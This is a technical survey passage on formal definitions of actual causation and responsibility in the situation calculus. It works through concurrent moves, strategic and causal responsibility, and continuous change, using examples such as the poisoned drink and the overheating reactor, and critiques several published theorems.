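A narrative in the basic situation calculus is a single sequence of actions, so it has to put Suzy's and Billy's throws in order, which a structural model doesn't. If two stones hit the bottle together, whichever hit we write first becomes the primary cause. The sequence also misrepresents what the agents could respond to, because whoever comes second acts in a situation that already includes the other's action. Some effects also need simultaneous actions. Two people can keep a table level by lifting both ends together, but if they lift one end after the other, glasses on it slide off.

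Karimian, Khan and Lespérance (2025), in *On the Semantics of Actual Causality in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, avoid this by using *synchronous game structures*, which De Giacomo, Lespérance and Pearce introduced in 2016. These are basic action theories with a fixed number of agents and only one kind of action, tick(m₁, …, mₙ), in which every agent i makes a *move* mᵢ at the same time. An agent knows all past moves but not what the others are about to do. A tick is possible if and only if each move in it is legal for the agent who makes it:

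Poss(tick(m₁, …, mₙ), s) ↔ LegalM(Ag₁, m₁, s) ∧ … ∧ LegalM(Agₙ, mₙ, s)

The successor-state axioms specify what each combination of moves does. Because a narrative is still a sequence, now of ticks, regression and the 2021 definition of causes still apply.

In one example, Billy has a large stone that breaks the bottle on the first throw. Suzy has two small stones, which she can pick up in one move, but she has to throw twice to break the bottle.

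| Time-stamp | Suzy's move | Billy's move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | picks up her stones | something else |
| 1 | throws | picks up his stone |
| 2 | something else | something else |
| 3 | throws | throws |

The bottle breaks at time-stamp 3. The 2021 definition makes that tick the primary cause and the ticks at 1 and 0 indirect causes, and it correctly leaves out the tick at 2. But a tick includes every agent's moves, so whatever Billy was doing at time-stamp 0 also counts as part of a cause.

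### Causes inside a joint move

To remove such moves, Karimian and colleagues add a move called *wait*, which is always legal and has no effects. They replace some of the moves in the primary cause with *wait*. The moves that remain are *sufficient* if the outcome still becomes true at that tick and stays true through the rest of the recorded narrative. They are *minimal* if we can't replace any more of them. The search then steps back as before to find what made the reduced tick possible and effective.

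At time-stamp 3, Suzy's throw is sufficient by itself, and so is Billy's. The search therefore splits and finds two chains:

- Suzy picks up her stones (0), throws (1) and throws again (3).
- Billy picks up his stone (1) and throws (3).

No chain includes both throws at time-stamp 3, because either could be replaced with waiting.

Sometimes a causal chain must include actions by both agents at the same time-stamp. Suppose the outcome is that the bottle is broken *and* Suzy has thrown at least once. For Billy's throw at time-stamp 3 to bring this about, Billy had to be holding his stone and Suzy had to have thrown already. Suzy's throw and Billy's pickup, both at time-stamp 1, together met these conditions. Neither action was sufficient alone, so both are in the chain, along with Suzy's pickup at time-stamp 0.

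Each of these chains lists moves that were together enough for the outcome, while a cause under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition lists events that, if changed together, would have prevented it. In a vote where a candidate needs six votes and gets seven, any six of the seven are enough to win, but changing any two makes the candidate lose. Karimian and colleagues cite Halpern's 2016 book for the view that the six-vote sets are the causes, but under the modified definition the causes are the pairs. Both kinds of set involve the same seven voters, so the difference matters only when we ask which groups were causes.

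### Extra causes that remain

Karimian and colleagues describe over-determination as a case where some of the supposed causes would have been enough without the rest. To rule it out, they prove that when chains differ only in their earliest tick, neither version of that tick can be a reduced form of the other. The theorem doesn't rule out unnecessary ticks, such as the repair of the cooling system that failed twice.

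The test for sufficiency has its own problem, because it replays the rest of the narrative exactly as recorded. Suppose Suzy breaks the bottle with her second throw at the same tick that Billy picks up his stone, and Billy throws one tick later. If we replace his pickup with waiting, his recorded throw becomes illegal, so the narrative is no longer executable. Suzy's throw therefore fails the test by itself, and Billy's pickup counts as part of the cause even though it didn't contribute to the breakage.

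This also refutes one of their *persistence* results, that a chain remains a chain as the narrative grows, provided the outcome stays true. The result holds for chains of whole ticks but not for reduced chains, because Billy's pickup becomes a cause only when he throws.

We could repair the example by replacing any later move that has become illegal with waiting, much as Liu and Belle skip impossible actions, but persistence would still fail. Suppose one person switches a lamp on while another locks the switch, and someone then presses "off". Before "off", switching the lamp on is sufficient. Afterwards the locking is needed too, because without it the lamp would have gone out. The new verdict is an improvement, since the achievement condition normally excludes actions that protect an outcome, but the locking counts under the definition only if it happens at the same tick as the switching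 on.

### Four kinds of responsibility

Karimian's (2025) master's thesis, *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution*, uses these chains to define who is responsible. Karimian, Khan and Lespérance (2026) present the same definitions in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*.

The definitions rely on *strategies*. A strategy gives an agent's move in every situation, including those that never arise. If we know every agent's strategy, we know which branch of the tree of situations would have come about if one of them had acted differently, which we can't tell from the tree alone.

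Let C be a group of agents, which may have only one member, and φ the outcome.

- C is *actively* responsible if its strategy guarantees that φ comes about whatever everyone else does, no smaller group could guarantee this, and φ was avoidable under some strategies for all the agents.
- C is *passively* responsible if φ has come about, all the agents have followed their strategies from the start, and at some earlier point C could have switched to another strategy under which φ would never have come about, with the others' strategies unchanged.
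- C is *causally* responsible if a single complete chain includes a move other than waiting by every member of C. (A complete chain is one that is not part of a longer one.)
- C has *combined* responsibility if it is both causally and passively responsible.

Active and passive responsibility are *strategic* because they depend on what the agents could have done. Passive responsibility is a but-for test on a group's strategy, while causal responsibility derives from the 2018 achievement chain.

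### The poisoned drink

The thesis illustrates the definitions with an attempted murder. Two killers can each put half a lethal dose in a drink. A waiter or either of the killers can serve it, and a guard can intervene up to the moment of serving. The outcome is that someone serves a fully poisoned drink and the guard has not intervened.

Both killers add their poison at the first tick, and the waiter serves the drink at the second. The guard never intervenes. The second killer plans to serve the drink at the third tick if nobody has served it by then.

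| Group | Causally responsible? | Passively responsible? | Combined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the two killers | yes | yes | yes |
| the waiter | yes | no | no |
| the guard | no | yes | no |

The chain consists of both poisonings and the serving. The guard did nothing that contributed, but could have prevented the attempt. The waiter contributed but could not have prevented the attempt, because the second killer would have served the drink instead. Karimian therefore concludes that neither causal nor passive responsibility implies the other.

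The killers are not *actively* responsible, because the guard could have stopped them whatever they did. Active responsibility is too strict a requirement for most crimes.

Chockler and Halpern's measure gives all these people the same degree of responsibility. In a structural model of the story, the outcome depends on each killer's poison and on the guard's inaction, so both killers and the guard have degree 1. The waiter also has degree 1, because we can hold "the second killer serves the drink" at its actual value, false.

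The strategies matter most for the waiter. As with the assassin who had a backup, the but-for verdict depends on whether we only delete the act from the record or ask what would have happened instead. The strategies make clear that we are asking the second question and let us answer it.

The definition does not consider the waiter's intentions, although Karimian and colleagues say that the waiter lacks "strategic intent" and is an innocent bystander. If the second killer had no backup plan, the waiter could have prevented the attempt by not serving the drink, and would have combined responsibility despite knowing no more about the poison. An assassin who deliberately poisons a victim's coffee while an infallible backup stands by gets the same three verdicts as the waiter.

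### Groups

If a group is causally responsible for an outcome, so is any smaller group within it, because a chain that includes moves by every member of the whole group includes moves by every member of any part. Passive responsibility instead extends to any larger group containing the responsible one, since the extra members can keep to their original strategies while the others change theirs. Karimian and colleagues note this second property and recommend looking at the smallest responsible groups.

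That advice is also needed for combined responsibility. As a group, the two killers and the waiter are causally responsible because all three have moves in the chain, and passively responsible because the killers are. The waiter therefore belongs to a group with combined responsibility, but the smallest such groups are the individual killers, since either could have prevented the attempt by withholding half the dose.

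A more serious problem arises when two agents each do enough to bring about the outcome. An example is the tick at which Suzy and Billy both throw, if each would have made the same moves whatever the other did.

| Group | Causally responsible? | Passively responsible? | Combined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy | yes | no | no |
| Billy | yes | no | no |
| Suzy and Billy | no | yes | no |

The two agents could have saved the bottle only by acting together, but no single chain includes moves by both. So nobody has combined responsibility for the broken bottle, either individually or as a pair. Each does have active responsibility, because each guaranteed the breakage. Allowing a group's members to contribute through different chains would give the pair combined responsibility, which seems closer to what most people would say.

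Karimian and colleagues also study how responsibility develops over time. Passive responsibility persists if everyone keeps to the same strategies and the outcome holds at the later point. For combined responsibility the outcome must also hold continuously in between, but the proof depends on the faulty result about reduced chains. They also link responsibility after the fact to *anticipation*, an agent's seeing in advance that its strategy may make it responsible. If a group anticipates passive responsibility and events then unfold according to the strategies, the group becomes responsible. (The printed statement assigns this responsibility at the earlier situation, where the outcome is still false. It should refer to the later one, and the agents must have followed the strategies from the start.)

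### One agent and its environment

*Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) introduced the distinction between anticipating and attributing responsibility. *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2025) develops it for a single agent facing an environment. The paper describes outcomes in linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "next", "until" and "always", so an outcome can concern a whole history, like "the plant was watered exactly once", without a special fluent to keep count.

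Their active responsibility is close to Karimian's, but they divide passive responsibility in two. It is *weak* if the agent had another strategy that would have avoided the outcome, given how the environment behaved. It is *strong* if that other strategy also *dominates* the chosen one, meaning it avoids the outcome in every environment where the chosen one does. An agent with strong passive responsibility has no excuse, because the alternative was at least as good whatever the environment did. An earlier version, *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024), called this kind "inexcusable".

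For example, suppose a robot has to make sure that a plant gets water exactly once in a day on which it may also rain. If the robot never waters the plant and no rain falls, it has weak passive responsibility for the failure. It doesn't have strong responsibility, because doing nothing would have been right if it had rained once. A robot that waters the plant both day and night does have strong responsibility, because it is certain to fail, whereas doing nothing would succeed if it rained once.

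De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an agent can always choose a strategy that avoids strong passive responsibility, while weak passive responsibility is often unavoidable. They therefore recommend the strong kind for agents that evaluate their own plans. However, the strong kind is harder to check. In the worst case, the time needed grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula for the outcome, whereas checking the weak kind needs memory that grows only polynomially with that length.

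After the event, an observer usually knows what the environment did but not what it would have done if the agent had acted differently. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore attribute weak passive responsibility if the agent could have avoided the outcome against at least one environment strategy that fits the history. This changes the verdict on the waiter. If we treat the other three people as the waiter's environment, the record is consistent with a second killer who would never have served the drink, so the waiter is passively responsible. To reach Karimian's verdict, we have to know the backup plan, which a court might never discover.

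Their theorem about attributing strong responsibility conflicts with their definition. Under the theorem, we check only whether the agent's strategy was undominated against the environments that fit the history. But the chosen strategy led to the outcome against all of those, so any alternative that avoids the outcome against even one of them dominates it. Strong responsibility then becomes the same as weak. Under the theorem, but not the definition, the robot that did nothing on a dry day is strongly responsible. The definition is preferable because it compares the strategies across all the weather the robot had to allow for.

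### What a causal role leaves out

De Giacomo and colleagues describe causal responsibility as necessary for both legal and moral responsibility. They use the term for what an agent made happen or let happen, which Karimian calls strategic responsibility. Karimian uses "causal responsibility" more narrowly, and in that sense the claim would imply that the guard, who contributed no move to the causal chain, was neither legally nor morally responsible. The same would be true of a doctor who stayed away while a patient died.

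Passive responsibility covers such omissions, but too many of them. A customer at the next table who could have knocked over the glass is passively responsible in the same way as the guard. Only the guard's job includes preventing murders, but none of these definitions represents duties. Karimian suggests adding a logic of obligations, so that a daycare worker would bear more responsibility for a muddy child than other bystanders do.

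The definitions in the thesis also don't account for what people know. The waiter didn't know about the poison, and the guard may not have either. Chockler and Halpern's notion of blame handles this better. If the waiter thought there was a one in a thousand chance that the drink was poisoned, the waiter's degree of blame is at most 1/1000, whether or not a killer had a backup plan. Calculating the degree of blame requires probabilities for what the waiter believed and a judgement about whether the waiter should have been more suspicious.

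Neither account considers intention. Someone who poisons a drink by mistake can have the same place in the causal chain as someone who does it on purpose. Karimian proposes adding goals and intentions, which Rostamigiv and Khan had already used to explain an agent's behaviour. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the merits of the alternatives. They say that President Truman was without question partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging whether dropping the bombs was morally reprehensible also requires considering his alternatives and their consequences.

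## Continuous change and a modified but-for test, 2024 to 2026

All the situation-calculus definitions so far assume that an outcome becomes true at the moment an action occurs, but many outcomes take longer. For example, a room may reach 20 degrees half an hour after someone turns up the thermostat. The last action before the room reached that temperature may be unrelated to the heating, such as closing a drawer.

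Khan and colleagues (2026) define the primary cause of such outcomes. Their main example is a nuclear reactor that overheats. The same paper also contains the example of the cooling system that failed twice.

### Laws that actions switch on and off

In Reiter's version of the situation calculus with time, actions have times but fluents do not. A quantity such as a ball's height gets a new value only when an action occurs, so finding its height in mid-flight requires adding an artificial action at that moment. *Hybrid Temporal Situation Calculus* (Batusov, De Giacomo and Soutchanski, 2018) removes this restriction by giving changing quantities a time argument. A situation lasts from one action to the next, and quantities can change during it.

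Ordinary fluents determine how they change. Dropping a ball makes the fluent Falling true, and catching the ball makes it false. As long as Falling is true, the velocity of ball b at time t is

vel(b, t, s) = vel(b, start(s), s) − g · (t − start(s))

where start(s) is the time when situation s begins and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The papers call a condition like Falling a "context", but it is not the same thing as the context condition of an action. We can instead say that a law is *in force* while its condition is true. Only actions switch laws on and off, and a quantity never has two laws in force at once. If it has none, it stays constant. Each quantity has a *state evolution axiom* that collects its laws, alongside the usual successor-state axioms. An action can also make a quantity jump to a new value at once.

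Batusov and colleagues extended regression to these theories and used it to trace an outcome to an action. In their example, 100 cars are waiting at a red light. At time 1 the light changes to a left arrow, which lets 10 cars through per unit of time, and at time 2 it changes to green, which lets 20 through. At time 3, 100 − 10 − 20 = 70 cars are left. To explain why fewer than 95 are left, they cite the change to the left arrow and the half unit of time the queue then took to fall to 95.

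### The overheating reactor

The reactor's core temperature has three laws, and it stays constant when none of them is in force:

| Pipe | Cooling system | Change per second |
|---|---|---|
| ruptured | failed | +100 degrees |
| ruptured | working | +35 degrees |
| intact | failed | +55 degrees |
| intact | working | none |

Engineers can repair only what is broken, but they can measure the radiation at any time. At first everything works and the core is at −50 degrees. The outcome is a core temperature of 1000 degrees or more.

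| Time-stamp | Time | Action | Temperature at that time | Change per second afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 s | the pipe ruptures | −50 | +35 |
| 1 | 15 s | the cooling system fails | 300 | +100 |
| 2 | 20 s | engineers measure the radiation | 800 | +100 |
| 3 | 26 s | engineers repair the pipe | 1400 | +55 |

The temperature reaches 1000 degrees at 22 s. The last action before then is the radiation measurement, which has no effect on the temperature. Reiter's version would do even worse, because it gives the temperature a value only when an action occurs. The outcome would be false at 20 s and true at 26 s, so the achievement condition would make the pipe repair the primary cause.

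### Finding the law in force

Khan and colleagues' definition has two steps:

1. Find the *achievement situation*. This is the earliest situation such that the outcome is true at its end and at every later moment up to the last action of the narrative.
2. Find the law in force in that situation. The primary cause of the outcome is the action that switched this law on, provided the law then stayed in force.

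In symbols, with γᵢ for the condition of one of the quantity's laws, action a at time-stamp t is the primary cause of φ in narrative s if

∃s*, i (AchvSit(s*, φ, s) ∧ CausesDirectly(a, t, γᵢ, s*))

AchvSit(s*, φ, s) means that s* is the achievement situation. CausesDirectly is the 2021 formula for a primary cause. The formula works here because a law's condition consists of ordinary fluents.

In the reactor example, the achievement situation lasts from the measurement at 20 s to the repair at 26 s. During this time, the temperature rises by 100 degrees per second under a law that applies when the pipe is ruptured and the cooling system has failed. The cooling failure made that condition true at 15 s, so it is the primary cause. The measurement did not activate any law. The rupture had already heated the core by 350 degrees, but it is not the primary cause because it did not activate the last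 law.

Mehmood and Khan (2024) had reached the same verdict on this example in *Towards a Definition of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, using an earlier version of the definition. They explain that the exact moment when an outcome came about is hard to define because there is always another instant between any two, so no instant comes immediately before that moment. They therefore looked for a whole situation instead, and required the outcome to be false just before the action that began it.

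In the master's thesis *Towards Root Cause Analysis in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, Mehmood (2025) calls this version "problematic/incomplete" and replaces it with the definition above. The 2024 version misses some cases. For example, someone lowers a ball from two metres to one metre above the ground and throws it upwards, and it has almost fallen back to the ground when the next action occurs. The outcome to be explained is that the ball is at most one metre up. Under the 2024 version, there is no achievement situation, because this was already true at the moment of the throw. Under the new version, the ball's flight is the achievement situation and the throw is the primary cause.

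Khan and colleagues also give a second definition, based on the contributors in the 2020 analysis. An action is a *direct possible contributor* if the outcome is false when the action occurs and the action switches on a law that is in force when the outcome later becomes true. The primary cause is the contributor whose law is in force in the achievement situation.

They describe the two definitions as equivalent, but their theorem states only that when both definitions give a cause, they give the same one. The second definition gives no cause for the ball, because the outcome was true when the throw occurred.

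### Replacing causes with idle actions

Neither definition involves a but-for test, so Khan and colleagues add one to justify them. They replace the primary cause with an *idle action* at the same time and position in the narrative. An idle action is always possible and has no effect. If the new narrative also has a primary cause, they replace that too, and continue until none is left. They call the result the *defused* situation.

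In the reactor example, one replacement is enough. Without the cooling failure, the core heats at 35 degrees per second from 5 s and reaches only 685 degrees by 26 s. The outcome is absent, and the cooling failure passes the test. (The thesis prints the figure as 615.)

Now suppose the engineers don't repair the pipe until 36 s. The cooling failure is still the primary cause, since the core reaches 1000 degrees at 22 s. But if we replace the cooling failure with an idle action, the ruptured pipe heats the core to 1000 degrees by 35 s and to 1035 by 36 s, so the rupture becomes the primary cause.

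The rupture was preempted even though it came before the primary cause. This is impossible in the discrete calculus, but with continuous change, an earlier action can start a slow process that a faster one, started later, overtakes.

When we replace the rupture as well, nothing heats the core and it stays at −50 degrees. The pipe repair also becomes impossible, because there is no rupture to repair. Khan and colleagues require only that the outcome no longer occurs or that the narrative becomes impossible. Both happen here, so the cooling failure passes the test.

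In another of Mehmood's examples, an event passes the test only because replacing it makes the narrative impossible. The pipe ruptures at 5 s, the cooling system fails at 15 s, the engineers measure the radiation at 26 s, and at 40 s they repair the cooling system instead of the pipe. If we replace the cooling failure with an idle action, the core still overheats, reaching 1175 degrees by 40 s. But the engineers can't repair a cooling system that hasn't failed, so the narrative is impossible. An impossible narrative has no primary cause under the definition, so the replacement stops there and the cooling failure passes the test.

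This success is weak because it shows only that the last repair depended on the failure. We could avoid this by also replacing any action that has become impossible with an idle action, much as Liu and Belle skip such actions. The rupture would then become the primary cause, and replacing it would leave the core at −50 degrees.

### The theorem and its exceptions

Khan and colleagues prove that every narrative with a primary cause has exactly one defused situation. Their main theorem states that if none of the quantity's laws was in force at the start, in the defused situation either the outcome is absent or the narrative has become impossible.

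The theorem needs the condition about the start. Suppose the cooling system has already failed at time 0, the pipe ruptures at 5 s, and engineers measure the radiation at 20 s. The rupture switches on the fastest law, so it is the primary cause of the overheating. But if we replace the rupture with an idle action, the core still heats at 55 degrees per second and reaches 1050 degrees by 20 s. No action switched on that law, so there is no further action to replace.

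For the same reason, some outcomes have no primary cause. In Mehmood's example, the cooling system has failed before the record begins, and nothing else goes wrong. The engineers measure the radiation at 10 s, when the core is at 500 degrees. They repair the cooling system at 22 s, when the core is at 1160 degrees, and measure the radiation again at 25 s. In the discrete calculus, if all the initial facts are settled, an outcome that is false at first and true at the end always has a primary cause. Here the outcome is also false at first, but the process that brings it about has already begun.

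The theorem also needs a condition that Khan and colleagues don't state. They assume that a quantity changes only when one of its laws is in force, but the calculus also allows an action to make it jump. Suppose the pipe ruptures at 5 s, at 10 s a valve lets in steam that instantly raises the core temperature by 1200 degrees, and engineers measure the radiation at 20 s. The steam heats the core from 125 degrees to 1325, but the definition makes the rupture the primary cause because the law it switched on is still in force after the jump. If we replace the rupture with an idle action, the steam still heats the core from −50 degrees to 1150. This narrative is possible and the outcome still occurs in it, but no law is in force, so no primary cause is left.

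Both problems disappear if we exclude jumps. Alternatively, we could treat any action that makes the outcome true by a jump as the outcome's primary cause.

### A bad definition can pass the test

Khan and colleagues warn that the theorem does not prove their definition correct, since it would also hold if the cause were defined as the last non-idle action in the narrative. In the original reactor example, that definition makes the pipe repair at 26 s the cause. As we replace each cause with an idle action, the next is the radiation measurement, then the cooling failure and finally the rupture. Once the rupture is replaced too, every action is idle and the core is at −50 degrees.

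The test is so lenient because it removes the supposed cause together with the other possible causes. If the outcome no longer occurs, we know that something we removed mattered, but not that the supposed cause did.

Their own definition can identify the wrong cause without the test detecting the error. Suppose the pipe ruptures at 5 s and the cooling system fails at 15 s, as before, but the engineers repair the pipe at 20 s and measure the radiation at 26 s. The core is at 800 degrees at 20 s. The repair slows the heating from 100 degrees per second to 55, so the core reaches 1000 degrees at about 23.6 s. The law that governs the temperature at that point applies only when the pipe is intact and the cooling system has failed. Because the repair made this law apply, the definition counts the *repair* as the primary cause of the overheating, even though the core would have overheated sooner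 without it, at 22 s.

The repair nevertheless passes the modified test:

| Actions replaced with idle ones | Temperature at 26 s | Primary cause |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1130 | the pipe repair |
| pipe repair | 1400 | the cooling failure |
| pipe repair, cooling failure | 685 | none |

The definition goes wrong because it selects the action that switched on the last law, even if that action did not bring the outcome closer. The plain but-for test reveals the mistake in the second row, where the core is hotter without the repair than with it.

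We could add a check like the one in the Halpern-Pearl definition of 2001, which requires the outcome to occur when the supposed cause is present and the other candidate causes are absent. If we replace only the cooling failure, the core is at 475 degrees when the engineers repair the pipe and gets no hotter, so the repair fails this check. But the check would sometimes be too strict. Suppose the cooling system fails at 20 s and the engineers repair the pipe at 36 s. The core then passes 1000 degrees as early as about 25 s because of the cooling failure, but without the rupture, the cooling failure would have heated the core to only 830 degrees by 36 s.

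### Combined outcomes and indirect causes

The 2026 definition covers only primary causes, and only for outcomes about a single quantity, such as "the core is at 1000 degrees or more". Mehmood's thesis gives preliminary rules for outcomes that combine two quantities. The primary cause of "A or B" is the primary cause of whichever part came about in the earlier situation. For "A and B", it is the later of the two parts' primary causes.

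The rule for "and" is doubtful because it picks the later action as the primary cause, even though the earlier action's effect may arrive last. In Mehmood's example, the pipe ruptures at 10 s and the cooling system fails at 20 s, so the core reaches 1000 degrees at 27 s. Mishandled fuel also adds 2 units of radiation per second from 11 s. Suppose the outcome is that the core is at 1000 degrees or more *and* the radiation is at 36 units or more. This outcome occurs at 29 s, when the radiation reaches 36 units, but the rule still makes the cooling failure the primary cause because it occurred after the mishandling.

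Mehmood expects that indirect causes can be found much as in the discrete calculus. The obvious method is to look for the actions that made it possible to switch on the last law. This correctly finds the rupture in the original reactor example, but it ignores how much earlier laws had already changed the quantity.

Suppose the pipe ruptures at 5 s and the engineers repair it at 25 s, when the core is at 650 degrees. The cooling system fails at 30 s, the core reaches 1000 degrees at about 36 s, and the narrative ends with a measurement at 40 s. Without the rupture, the core would have reached only 500 degrees by 40 s. The method includes the repair because the last law requires an intact pipe, and it includes the rupture only because the rupture made the repair possible. An adequate definition would have to count the 700 degrees of heating that the rupture caused.

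Nobody has implemented the definition yet. Mehmood suggests extending Khan and Soutchanski's 2020 program, and the regression method of Batusov and colleagues would provide a basis for this.

### Can a delay be a cause?

*Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables* (Peters and Halpern, 2021) extends structural models to continuous change. Ordinary structural equations are not enough in continuous time because a quantity's value depends on earlier values and there is always another moment in between, so we can't solve the equations one after another. Peters and Halpern's generalized models instead specify directly what would result from each permitted intervention. They cover differential equations and systems that mix continuous change with sudden switches. Khan and colleagues write that Peters and Halpern's research is the only other work linking actual causation with continuous change,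 and that it doesn't define a cause. But Peters and Halpern do say how to define one, stating that the Halpern-Pearl definition applies "almost without modification".

*Counterfactual Explanations for MITL Violations* (Finkbeiner, Jahn and Siber, 2024) defines causes for *timed automata*, which are machines that move between a finite number of states according to clocks. MITL is a logic for stating timing requirements. In the paper's example, two components must never be in a critical state together, and each has to stay there for exactly three time units once it enters. The first enters at time 1 and the second at time 2, so they overlap.

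Finkbeiner and colleagues find four causes: each component's entry and each component's delay before entering. The second component's delay of two time units is a cause because the overlap would not have occurred if that component had waited longer. The first component's entry fails the plain but-for test because that component would have entered later anyway. It counts as a cause only when they also allow resets to what actually happened, in the style of the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. Their prototype computes such causes.

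Under Khan and colleagues' definition, only actions can be causes, so a delay can't be one. In the original reactor example, if the engineers had repaired the pipe at 21 s instead of 26 s, the core would have been at 900 degrees when the narrative ended. Their delay therefore passes a but-for test, at least for the outcome at the end of the narrative.
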